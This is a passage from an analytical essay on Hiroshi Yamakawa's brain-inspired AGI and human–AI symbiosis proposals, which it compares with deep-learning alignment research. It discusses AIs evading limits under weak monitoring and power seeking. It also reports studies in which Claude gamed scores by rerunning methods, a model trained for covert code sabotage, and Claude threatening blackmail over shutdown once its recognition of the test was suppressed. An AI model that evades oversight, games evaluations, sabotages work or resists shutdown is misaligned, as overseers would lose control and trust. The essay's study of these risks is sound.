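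Yamakawa's 2021 paper on the method was subtitled "Accelerating the development of artificial general intelligence by referring to the brain". By 2024, his plans did not require his own movement to build AGI first. He wrote that people should be ready to convert the earliest AGI into a human-like form, whoever built it. WBAI would therefore produce and publish the design for human brain-morphic AGI as soon as possible.

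In March 2026, Yamakawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji published *The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence: Experiential Understanding and Partial Knowability* in a special issue on AI and neuroscience of *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). A title is limited evidence, but this one places the value of brain-like AGI in an era that already has universal intelligence, when reaching that intelligence sooner can no longer be the reason to build brain-like AGI. Together with the 2024 plan, the title shows that the case for copying the brain now rests mainly on understanding between humans and AIs.

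This change protects the programme from the success of language models, which had undermined its argument about speed. But WBAI still has a deadline, because a bridge is most useful if it is ready when superintelligence arrives. The functional half of the design covers only some brain regions so far. The company that built the first AGI would also have to agree to convert it, or to build a second system from WBAI's plans. Either would take money and time during a race, and Yamakawa did not explain what would persuade the company to do either.

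### NAIA and benevolent convergence

In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, Yamakawa (2025) looked for reasons why a superintelligence might want to cooperate with humans, since an intermediary can carry messages between the two sides but cannot make the superintelligence want to cooperate. NAIA, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement, is an organisation he wants to create as the main point of contact between people and advanced AIs.

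Yamakawa begins with instrumental convergence, which he expects to make advanced AIs seek survival. At first this would protect people, because the AIs would still need human help. As an AI became more independent, it would have less reason to cooperate and might decide that "betrayal" served it better, by which he means a calculated response to circumstances, without implying resentment.

For the later stage, he places his hope in the benevolent convergence hypothesis, which holds that some advanced AIs may come to have benevolent values under certain conditions. He calls it unproven and a best case. In his account, whether an AI preserves humanity depends on its ethics and its self-interest. The ethics may come from human alignment work or from the AI's own moral development. If self-interest stopped protecting people in 2045 and benevolence arrived only in 2060, neither would protect them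 for fifteen years. He therefore wants people to hasten benevolent convergence and to avoid extinction before it happens.

Yamakawa writes that the conditions concern the AI's environment, initial design and algorithms, and that researchers still have to identify them. Until they do, the hypothesis is hard to test, because if an AI became hostile, a supporter could always answer that some condition had been missing. The word "some" also makes the claim weaker than people need, because one benevolent AI might be unable to protect them from several others.

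A companion paper, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025), argues for adopting the hypothesis anyway, because human efforts would be futile if benevolent convergence were impossible but can affect the outcome if it is possible. This may be a sensible reason to act on the hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true. The claim of futility also goes too far, since people could still try to stay in control or decide not to build superintelligence.

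The proposed mechanism is emergent machine ethics, in which AIs develop and revise ethical standards by interacting with each other and their environment. Yamakawa expects them to discover rules that favour stability and discourage destruction, even if they do not start from human values. This is plausible because agents that meet repeatedly and can hurt each other often do better by cooperating. But such rules protect those who take part in the bargain, so they could leave people unprotected, as could the standards of the immune system's guardians.

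Yamakawa wants to keep some control over AIs while these ethics develop. Some safeguards, such as a ban on large-scale harm, would be non-negotiable, and AIs could develop the rest of their ethics more freely. He worries that stricter limits would give AIs a reason to evade them. Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 6 from working within its limits. Evading them would bring 10, but there is a 50% chance that people would catch it and leave it with nothing. Evasion is worth 5 on average, so the AI complies. If people tighten the limits until compliance is worth only 4, evasion becomes the better choice unless they also raise the chance of detection above 60%. His warning therefore applies mainly to strict rules with weak monitoring.

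NAIA would combine these measures. A council would make its main decisions, with selected AIs as special advisers. Auditors would widen or narrow an AI's permissions according to its behaviour, and a separate framework would estimate the risk of betrayal. Yamakawa hopes that publicising this risk would also discourage wars, because leaders would fear that a major conflict could turn AIs against them. He suggests that companies might accept NAIA's audits to gain access to participating countries' markets.

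This last incentive is the most practical part of the plan, since governments already set conditions for selling products. The organisation would be in a difficult position, because Yamakawa wants AIs to trust it more than any other human organisation, while people would depend on it to restrict those AIs when necessary. He describes NAIA as primarily a concept that needs further research and legal work. The proposal has had little public criticism on the forum LessWrong, where his author page, *Hiroshi Yamakawa*, shows no comments on it.

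### The manifesto and its treaty

In June 2025 Yamakawa turned from research proposals to a public appeal, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*. He released it under his own name and scheduled its official announcement for 13 June at Interop Tokyo, a technology event. Signatories endorse a single sentence that describes symbiosis between diverse intelligences, including humans and AIs, as "humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future". These intelligences would protect each other's well-being and prevent catastrophes.

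The sentence is broad enough that someone can sign it while believing that the route will probably fail, as long as the alternatives look worse. Nine people had signed by 10 June, including Yampolskiy, who argues that people cannot control advanced AI, and Shunichi Amari, who works on the mathematics of information processing in the brain. Others were Tadahiro Taniguchi, the software researcher Mark S. Miller, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, a manga artist and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase. Their signatures show that people with quite different views find the aim attractive, but not that they agree on how to achieve it.

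In the accompanying text, Yamakawa gave more specific aims. He wanted to encourage leading AIs to respect the well-being of diverse intelligences, to build a good relationship with those AIs, and to help people adapt to changes in their own ethics. In the short term, he also wanted to suppress human conflicts that harmed the AIs. The last aim needs limits that he did not give, because a strike at a data centre or a protest against a new one could count as a harmful conflict.

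That July he presented four measures for reaching symbiosis, which *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises. They were emergent machine ethics, the AI immune system, a mutual benefit treaty, and resilient human organisations that AIs would trust. The treaty would be an international framework for joint defence by humans and AIs. It would run the other systems worldwide and keep them going after the singularity. The organisations would help manage a change from human-led government to shared government and finally to AI-led government.

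The report covers the treaty in a single line, so its most important terms are open. A treaty needs parties that can make promises and a way of responding when one breaks them. An AI might copy itself a thousand times or redesign its values, and it is unclear which versions the treaty would still bind. States often keep their agreements because they want something from each other or fear retaliation. Once government had passed to the AIs, people would need the treaty more but have fewer ways to respond to a breach.

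### The dialogues and the new organisation

Many people hesitated to sign, so Yamakawa began a series of public discussions about their objections. Yamakawa's *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* lists four events in 2025, held on 15 July, 22 July, 22 August and 23 December. The August event was about the difficulties of emergent machine ethics.

At the first, the panellists discussed why support was growing slowly. Some people expect AI to improve so quickly that it will dominate before symbiosis can form. Others work for AI companies whose official position is that AI is a tool, so signing would be awkward for them even if they agree. Some simply fear a more intelligent being.

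Matsubara argued that people did not have to choose between treating AI as a tool and treating it as a partner. His example was shogi. Programs now easily beat the best players, but professionals study with them, and Sota Fujii used them to become the first person to hold eight major titles at once. This is good evidence that people can flourish in an activity after machines surpass them. But players can keep working with a shogi program for as long as they find it useful, because it has no plans of its own and cannot refuse to help, whereas an independent superintelligence could end the relationship whenever it wanted.

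The most direct challenge to obedience came from Yusuke Hayashi, a director of the AI Alignment Network, at the second event. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes his mathematical work with Takahashi, which found that a theoretically ideal intelligence would maximise its empowerment, meaning the range of actions open to it. Hayashi concluded that such an agent would drift away from human instructions towards its own objectives, and that this made symbiosis and an immune system indispensable. A real AI might behave differently from this idealised agent. If the result does apply, it is also a problem for symbiosis, because an agent that wants as many options as possible may treat people's claims on land and energy as restrictions.

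Hayashi suggested that people might guide AIs through "cognitive warfare", by spreading information that changes the beliefs of groups of agents, much as an election campaign tries to change voters' minds. This could be useful when people cannot shut the agents down. But it is hard to combine with mutual trust, especially if the agents discover that some of the information is false. He also reported simulations in which language models with opposing opinions moved towards the middle when they talked. The simulations show that AIs can adjust to each other, but two AIs could also compromise on a policy that is bad for people.

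Kazuya Saginawa, the head of bitgrit, asked who would decide what counted as deviant behaviour in a society of AIs with different beliefs. Yamakawa replied that disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates, but disagreements about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. In the river example, measurements can settle how much water the fish need but not how much the fish are worth, and the farmers and the AI would still have to agree on who writes the rules.

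The AI Alignment Network's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter now organises the work on the manifesto. Yamakawa chairs a council with thirteen other members, whose fields include AI, neuroscience, philosophy, law and the sociology of risk. The chapter also took over the work on NAIA and relaunched its website on 1 March 2026. When it was founded, the chapter had not yet formulated its mission and was looking for researchers, staff and donations.

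### When a superintelligence needs nothing from people

Mutual alignment is hardest with an AI that can maintain its own machines, doesn't need human labour and has little to fear from anyone. Suppose one person's help is worth 1 unit of resources a year to the AI, and keeping that person alive takes 3, including land and energy it could have used for something else. If trade is its only reason to keep people, the AI loses 2 units a year on each of them. Better negotiation can't fix this, because no agreement makes the exchange benefit both sides.

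Coexistence then requires something that closes the gap of 2.

| What could close the gap | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cares about people | It values each life at more than 2 | An intelligent agent need not care |
| People can retaliate | A 3% chance of damage worth 100 per person is an expected cost of 3 | Better defences reduce the chance below 2% |
| Other AIs protect people | They impose a penalty above 2 | They may not need people either |
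| People may be useful later | A 1% chance of help worth 300 has an expected value of 3 | The AI may learn the same things from an archive |
| People become cheaper to support | Upkeep falls from 3 to below 1 | The AI may still want the land and energy |

Yamakawa lists this case among the open problems in the NAIA proposal. He writes that people must ensure an independent AI continues to see cooperation as beneficial. He hopes emergent machine ethics can help, but leaves the incentives for later research. Of the five possibilities, only care does not depend on the AI's weakness or on someone else's power. It is also the one Yamakawa had examined in most detail before NAIA.

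*Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (Yamakawa, 2024) describes an ethic that values all sentient beings, whether or not they are useful to the superintelligence. Yamakawa acknowledges a conflict with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence alone is no reason to expect an AI to become kind. *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (Yamakawa and Hayashi, 2024) therefore proposes "superintelligent ethics induction", which is meant to make a benevolent ethic more likely even after AI leaves human control.

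The AI might need to care about people only a little. If its income were 3 trillion units a year, the total shortfall for 8 billion people would be 16 billion, or about half of one per cent of that income. A superintelligence that cared slightly could easily cover this, but one that did not care at all would have a reason to save even that amount.

Universal altruism also differs from care for humans in particular. Suppose 3 units of resources a year can support one person or 3,000 happy digital minds. An AI that valued all sentient beings equally would have a strong moral reason to choose the digital minds. People would be safer if it also believed that those already alive had a right to stay alive, whatever else it could do with the resources. Yamakawa's appeal to dignity might support such a right, if the AI accepted it for humans as well as for itself.

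The LessWrong objection was that equal coexistence presupposes solved alignment or control. On these figures, that is correct for a completely indifferent AI, because people would have to supply all 2 units from outside and might have no way to do so. The reader who replied conceded that people would have little to offer an all-powerful superintelligence. But the reader was discussing an AI that was neither entirely aligned nor entirely misaligned, and suggested that work on symbiosis could reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale).

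An AI of this kind might value each life at 1.5. It would then be only half a unit short:

1 (help) + 1.5 (care) − 3 (upkeep) = −0.5

If people reduced their upkeep from 3 to 2.4, the balance would rise to +0.1 and the AI would have a reason to keep them. Practical work on coexistence can therefore determine the outcome in the intermediate cases. The probability of those cases is unknown, and the reply's only claim about it is that it is not negligible.

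The reply's other point, that coexistence need not be equal, is true of the sentence people sign, but the announcement calls for "equal coexistence with AI". In the example, people survive because a much stronger party tolerates a small burden, and that relationship could end whenever the party's values or the burden changed.

### Whom the bridge would serve

A human brain-morphic AI would often have to choose between its roles. If a society of superintelligences decided to stop supporting people but keep a detailed archive of their culture, the AI would have to oppose this as an advocate. As a preserver, it could accept the decision, since human culture would survive. As a successor, it might even benefit from the resources people no longer used. Yamakawa wants one kind of AI to fill all these roles but does not say which would take priority.

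The bridge's loyalty would also depend on who owned its computers. If superintelligences owned them, it would depend on them for its existence, and telling people an unwelcome truth could put it at risk. If people owned them, the superintelligences might treat it as a spy. A human-like mind would probably notice these pressures and might respond as many human officials do, by telling each side what it wants to hear. It would also have an interest in remaining the only interpreter, because both sides would then need it.

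People could reduce this danger by using several bridges, built by different groups and running on separate computers. In human diplomacy, each side can bring its own interpreter, and either interpreter can object when the other mistranslates. WBAI plans to publish its design, which would make independent bridges easier to build. But bridges built to the same design could fail in the same way, as identical monitors can, and comparing their translations would then reveal fewer mistakes.

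People could also test a bridge before relying on it by asking it to explain AI systems that researchers already understand well and checking its account. In some tests, the bridge could lose something by being honest, such as access to faster computers. A bridge that remained truthful even then would deserve more trust than one that only matched the brain. The tests would be least informative about a bridge's accounts of real superintelligences, because nobody would have an independent account to compare them with.

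## How far the brain-inspired starting point explains the Japanese views

The bridge AI, the immune system and the treaty are all meant for a world that most alignment researchers hope to prevent. Those researchers mostly work on existing language models and try to keep people in charge of them. Yamakawa and his colleagues copy the brain, and that method may have led them to their views on safety. But the explanation could also be that they share a country, that they share an interest in what happens after superintelligence arrives, or that Yamakawa wrote or co-wrote much of the work.

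### What each group studies and what it counts as success

| | Whole brain architecture researchers | Deep-learning-centred alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| System studied | Brain-based designs and imagined societies of advanced AIs | Trained neural networks, mostly language models |
| Kind of evidence | Thought experiments, diagrams, mathematics, a few simulations | Benchmarks, audits, experiments inside models |
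| Human control | Likely to end, so people should prepare | Worth keeping, with help from AI if necessary |
| Status of AI | Possible partner, successor or holder of rights | Mainly a system to correct |
| Success | People survive and live well alongside AI | Models behave better and stay capable |

These are tendencies with exceptions on both sides. Ichisugi, for instance, wanted robots to put serving people first.

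Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, worked in the deep-learning tradition. They used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to research ways to make other models behave better. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

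The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when a method helps on only some of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

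For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on another benchmark that Claude had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods, and Claude did better on all seven failures they covered. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, Claude had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

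Chen and colleagues define power seeking as behaviour that a benchmark can detect, such as secretly acquiring something for an unnecessary advantage, and they reduced it in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Yamakawa, by contrast, expects power seeking from any sufficiently advanced AI as a result of instrumental convergence. Both could be right, since a small model may learn to behave well on tests while a superintelligence still has reasons to take power.

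Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to check, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, Claude has no score to improve. Many of the dangers Yamakawa worries about have no benchmark because no superintelligence exists to test.

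The study also shows that human control of deep-learning work is becoming less direct. People chose what to measure, but Claude chose the methods, and it did no better when it started from a human researcher's idea. According to Anthropic's summary, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, also retrained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An earlier post, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), asked what people will do once models become smarter than them. Yamakawa asks the same question, but Anthropic looks for an answer in experiments on weaker models.

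Such experiments can miss serious problems. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It responded by adding tests for the behaviour it had missed. Yamakawa could reasonably take the same failure as a reason to prepare for the loss of control. Still, the experimenters have the important advantage that they can learn from events that they were wrong, while nothing short of superintelligence could disprove most of Yamakawa's claims.

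### Contact between the two groups

The groups knew of each other, so ignorance does not explain their disagreement. Yamakawa was discussing Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments in 2015, and WBAI helped translate the Asilomar principles in 2017. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and well-known advocate of keeping AI under human control, took part in an online symposium on AI and brain science in October 2020. The symposium led to a 2022 paper by Doya, Ema, Hiroaki Kitano, Masamichi Sakagami and Russell, *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies*.

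Part of the paper describes Russell's alternative to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. With a fixed objective, even a machine told only to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, like the chess machine in Omohundro's example. In what Russell calls an assistance game, the machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and learns about them from people's choices.

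Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks and the user stops the plan only if it is bad, the average is 6, so the robot has a reason to ask. If it were certain the plan was good, it would gain nothing by asking. The method therefore depends on the robot staying uncertain and never ruling out what people really want.

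The paper also draws on robots called Cyber Rodents, which Doya had helped develop. The robots recharged themselves from battery packs and exchanged parts of their programs by infrared. Over time the colony evolved its own rewards, which encouraged the robots to find batteries and to "mate". The experiment shows on a small scale that machines can acquire goals connected with survival and reproduction without an engineer choosing them.

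Doya and colleagues propose to deal with such machines by borrowing from democracy. They argue that no single program should have unlimited control, and that different kinds of open-source AI should have overlapping abilities, explain their answers and review one another's decisions. This is close to Yamakawa's idea of AIs that arbitrate and keep watch, but they add that human participation should be mandatory except in simple, routine matters. They describe their proposal and Russell's as "rather orthogonal", meaning that designers could combine them.

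Doya's contact with the movement is documented, since he later gave the keynote at WBAI's first international workshop, but any influence on Yamakawa's safety ideas is undocumented. Yamakawa had already published his paper on peace among AIs in 2019. Their ideas could be similar because either man influenced the other or because both drew on a shared source.

The Japan AI Alignment Conference in 2023 brought Yamakawa into more direct contact with alignment researchers. He gave a talk there titled "Whole Brain Architecture Approach for AGI development", according to the publication list on the University of Tokyo's *Brain-Inspired Intelligence* page. The title suggests that he went to present his engineering method. The following year he argued against treating superintelligence as a tool. He may have sharpened that view in discussions at the conference, but this is a guess from the order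 of events.

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) now includes people who work in both traditions. Its members Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi do technical theory, while its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter continues Yamakawa's programme. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computation, so no machine could run it. A related model, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible future.

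The paper connects these agents with empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about. If an agent can reliably reach four different outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it can reach only two, its empowerment is 1 bit. In simplified form, the central equation is:

estimated empowerment = true empowerment − distance from ideal behaviour

As the agent learns, it behaves more like the ideal agent, the distance falls to zero, and the estimate rises. From this, Hayashi and Takahashi derive that an ideal agent may seek power out of a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, as well as to secure future rewards. Hayashi later took this result to the second symbiosis dialogue.

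The equation does not establish this by itself. Suppose one agent is in a place with 1 bit of empowerment and another is in a place with 2. Once both have learned perfectly, their estimates are 1 and 2, the highest possible in each place, but the equation gives the first agent no reason to move. That reason comes from the paper's further argument that an agent with more options can explore more and find better strategies, which is close to the usual case for instrumental convergence. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

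In the paper, power seeking is a problem for designers to moderate, but at the dialogue Hayashi treated it as a reason for symbiosis. A result about power seeking can support either response, depending on whether one believes designers will be able to moderate it. Hayashi and Takahashi thank both Yamakawa and the alignment researcher known as davidad, which documents their contact with people on both sides.

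### Other researchers who start from the brain

If studying the brain led people towards symbiosis, neuroscientists in other countries should have reached similar conclusions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at American institutions, provides a good test. It assesses eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer, including training AI on recordings of brain activity, working out what rewards the brain learns from, and building detailed simulations of brains.

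Part of their argument is almost the same as Yamakawa's. They write that people already have experience of dealing with human-like intelligence, so AI that resembles it could be easier to live with. But they also point to human war, bias and manipulation, and recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. They judge each proposal by whether it would help AI cope with unexpected situations, do what people mean, or let people check that it works properly, all of which serve human control.

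They also prefer proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do, whereas Yamakawa originally meant his method to speed up the development of AGI. Both groups study the brain for ideas, but they disagree about whether faster progress is an advantage.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Anthony Zador, one of Mineault's co-authors, suggested that alignment researchers could take inspiration from the instincts that make social animals cooperate, which people have harnessed through domestication. Domestication changes animals to suit people, so it is a poor model for a relationship between equals. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends adding actions, a more modular structure and a memory for past events to today's large models, partly to make them safer and easier to interpret. Byrnes, who also starts from the brain, wants to work out how to give AGI safe motives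 before anyone builds it. None of these researchers concludes that people should prepare to share government with AI.

Neuroscience has also helped researchers inspect ordinary language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, tests an idea from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that mostly work unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a small shared workspace, where the other systems can use it.

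In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns inside Claude that make it more likely to say a particular word later. They call these patterns, taken together, the J-space. In one test, they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" never appears in the question, but the pattern for it appears inside the model. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they suppressed the whole J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but lost almost all ability to reason in several steps.

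The technique has uses in safety work. Researchers trained a model to sabotage code, and during an ordinary coding task its J-space contained patterns for "secretly" and "fraud", even where the code looked unremarkable. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but did not. Its J-space indicated that it had recognised the situation as fictional. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with this suspicion, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

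These results pose a problem for one argument for brain-based design. Claude's workspace emerged during training without anyone building it in, which suggests that a network can develop some brain-like organisation without engineers copying the brain's wiring. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory for the human brain, were impressed but cautious. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), lists several differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, while Claude processes each piece of text in one direction. They also expect the brain to have special cells for its workspace, whereas the J-space shares ordinary units with everything else in the network.

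This last difference matters for Yamakawa's brain-based interpretability, which depends on matching each part of an AI to a part of the nervous system. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar function without a matching part. Their method would let people inspect an AI that wasn't designed to resemble the brain, which Yamakawa's method does not allow. Liang (2026), of the Tokyo laboratory led by the movement's co-founder Matsuo, presented slides on the finding the same month. The slides don't show that it has changed anybody's plans.

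Choosing a design unlike today's language models does not lead researchers to favor symbiosis either. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts to guarantee safety through design avoid neural networks or depart from the standard way of building leading models. Its main example is Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Scientist AI's designers want to keep AI from becoming the kind of independent agent that Yamakawa would give rights to.

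Within the Japanese movement, Takahashi used physics and economics to predict a world of interdependent AIs. His argument would need little change if every AI in it were a language model. The brain-inspired starting point therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for the movement's broader views. It is much more closely connected to the ideas that human-like AI would be easier to understand and could act as a bridge.

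### Culture in Japan and China

Yamakawa has offered a cultural explanation. According to an opinion piece on NDTV, he told Nikkei Asia that people in Asia are more likely to see machines as peers than as adversaries, and contrasted the American Terminator with the friendly Japanese robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. As support, the piece cites an Ipsos survey in which 25% of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 64% of Americans.

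The gap is large, but being nervous about products is very different from having views about superintelligence. Someone may feel relaxed about a translation app and still object to giving an AI sovereignty. Low worry also doesn't describe Yamakawa, who thinks advanced AI could end humanity. At most, the figures may predict that Japanese researchers take less interest in the dangers.

Population size also makes culture seem less decisive. At most 75% of Japanese respondents and 36% of Americans were not nervous about AI, a ratio of about two to one. But the United States has nearly three times as many people as Japan, so if the survey is representative, it probably has more people who feel comfortable with AI. Culture could make a proposal like Yamakawa's more likely in Japan, but the survey cannot explain why he made it when so many others did not.

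Fiction is even weaker evidence, because anyone can choose examples that fit their argument. American films have friendly robots too, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*. If Japanese culture made equality with AI an obvious idea, Yamakawa should have found it easier to collect signatures in Japan, but many people hesitated to sign.

The ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence are better evidence because they deal directly with the status of AI. Doya and colleagues explain that Article 9, which extends the organisation's rules to AI itself, implies that an AI could become a "quasi-member" of society and raises the question of whether it would have basic rights. Yamakawa knew of this article, since he cited it in 2017. But the committee added it to encourage discussion about what AI should become, and it asks AI to obey human rules. An organisation can accept all of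 that without wanting AI to share in government.

China offers another test. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his colleagues argue that people and superintelligent AI should shape their values together, an idea very close to mutual alignment. They expect such an AI to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Their principles for people include respecting an AI's privacy, and their principles for AI include showing altruism and accepting constraints. Both should respect different kinds of intelligence.

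Zeng and colleagues, however, emphasize human oversight more. They want people to have the final say and AI to help find and correct its own faults. External supervisors would enforce limits that an AI must never cross, such as those protecting human safety. Developers would also have to give AI empathy and a sense of self early, while they could still control it. A sense of self worries many alignment researchers because it could strengthen an AI's interest in its own survival. Zeng and colleagues consider it necessary because they think an AI can understand harm to others only by starting from its own experience.

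In their co-alignment proposal, Zeng and colleagues refer to the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming on good and evil, but also to Descartes and to the American philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the care that mammals give their young. They were also familiar with deep-learning alignment work and cite a large amount of it, including methods from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of their 57 references is to Yamakawa or Takahashi, so any influence from Tokyo is undocumented, and the two groups may have reached similar ideas independently.

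Zeng's laboratory specialises in brain-inspired AI, so his case does not distinguish the influence of neuroscience from that of culture. It does show that symbiosis is not only a Japanese idea, which makes an explanation based on Astro Boy less convincing. A broader East Asian tradition could still have contributed, but there is little direct evidence of how.

### Looking beyond the loss of control

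A third possibility is that Yamakawa studies a later period. Researchers who want to reduce deception in a current model can train it and measure the result. There is no society of superintelligences to test yet, so anyone asking how one would treat people has to rely on thought experiments. This explains much of the difference in evidence between the two groups.

If the forecast of 2030 that Yamakawa relayed is right, the later period may not be far away. He differs from most alignment researchers more in the stage of AI development he studies than in when he expects it to arrive.

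Even so, people who consider what happens when AI surpasses humans disagree about what to do. Bostrom wanted reliable controls first, *Keep the Future Human* opposes building a superintelligence at all, and Anthropic is looking for ways to oversee one. Looking that far ahead therefore does not by itself explain Yamakawa's answer.

His answer follows more naturally from his beliefs that people will probably lose control of superintelligence and will find it very hard to stop its development. Someone who holds both beliefs will see little point in working on control or campaigning for a halt, and has little left to do except prepare for survival or improve relations with the AI.

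| Position | Starts from the brain | Japan or China | Expects control to fail | Expects development to continue | Supports partnership with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichisugi in 2014 | Yes | Yes | No, if regulation works | Yes | No |
| Yamakawa since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes, with human oversight |
| Mineault and colleagues | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes | No |
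| *Keep the Future Human* | No | No | Yes | No, people can stop | No |
| Yampolskiy | No | No | Yes | Uncertain | Signed the manifesto |

These few cases were useful because they differ, so they cannot show how common each view is. They show that a researcher can start from the brain and reject partnership, or support partnership without starting from the brain. Zeng and colleagues' position is the hardest to explain by the two beliefs, because they support partnership while hoping to keep some control.

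### The influence of a few authors

Much of what looks like a shared Japanese position comes from Yamakawa, who alone wrote the manifesto and the first proposals for post-singularity symbiosis and NAIA. The movement would look very different without his work, though Ichisugi would still want regulation, and Takahashi would still describe several possible futures without asking people to welcome any of them.

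Yamakawa's support for brain-based AGI cannot by itself explain why his conclusions changed. He has held that position since 2013, but over the same period his focus moved from human steering of AIs to a voluntary handover, and then to survival and mutual adjustment. His growing doubt that people could keep control is a more likely reason, although he may also have responded to critics and to the rapid progress of language models.

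Hayashi, Okamoto and Endo have since written with Yamakawa on symbiosis, and others sit on his council at ALIGN. Some may have held similar views before they met him, while others may have changed their minds through working with him. Joint papers and membership lists are evidence that they worked together, but not of who persuaded whom.

The two beliefs behind Yamakawa's answer also have documented sources outside both Japan and brain research. He took his early account of instrumental convergence from Omohundro, and he cites the worldwide race to develop AI as a reason nobody will stop. His training in neuroscience and neural networks had more influence on his remedy, which is to build a copy of the human brain to speak for humans. Many people fear that superintelligence will escape human control, but few of them would propose this remedy.
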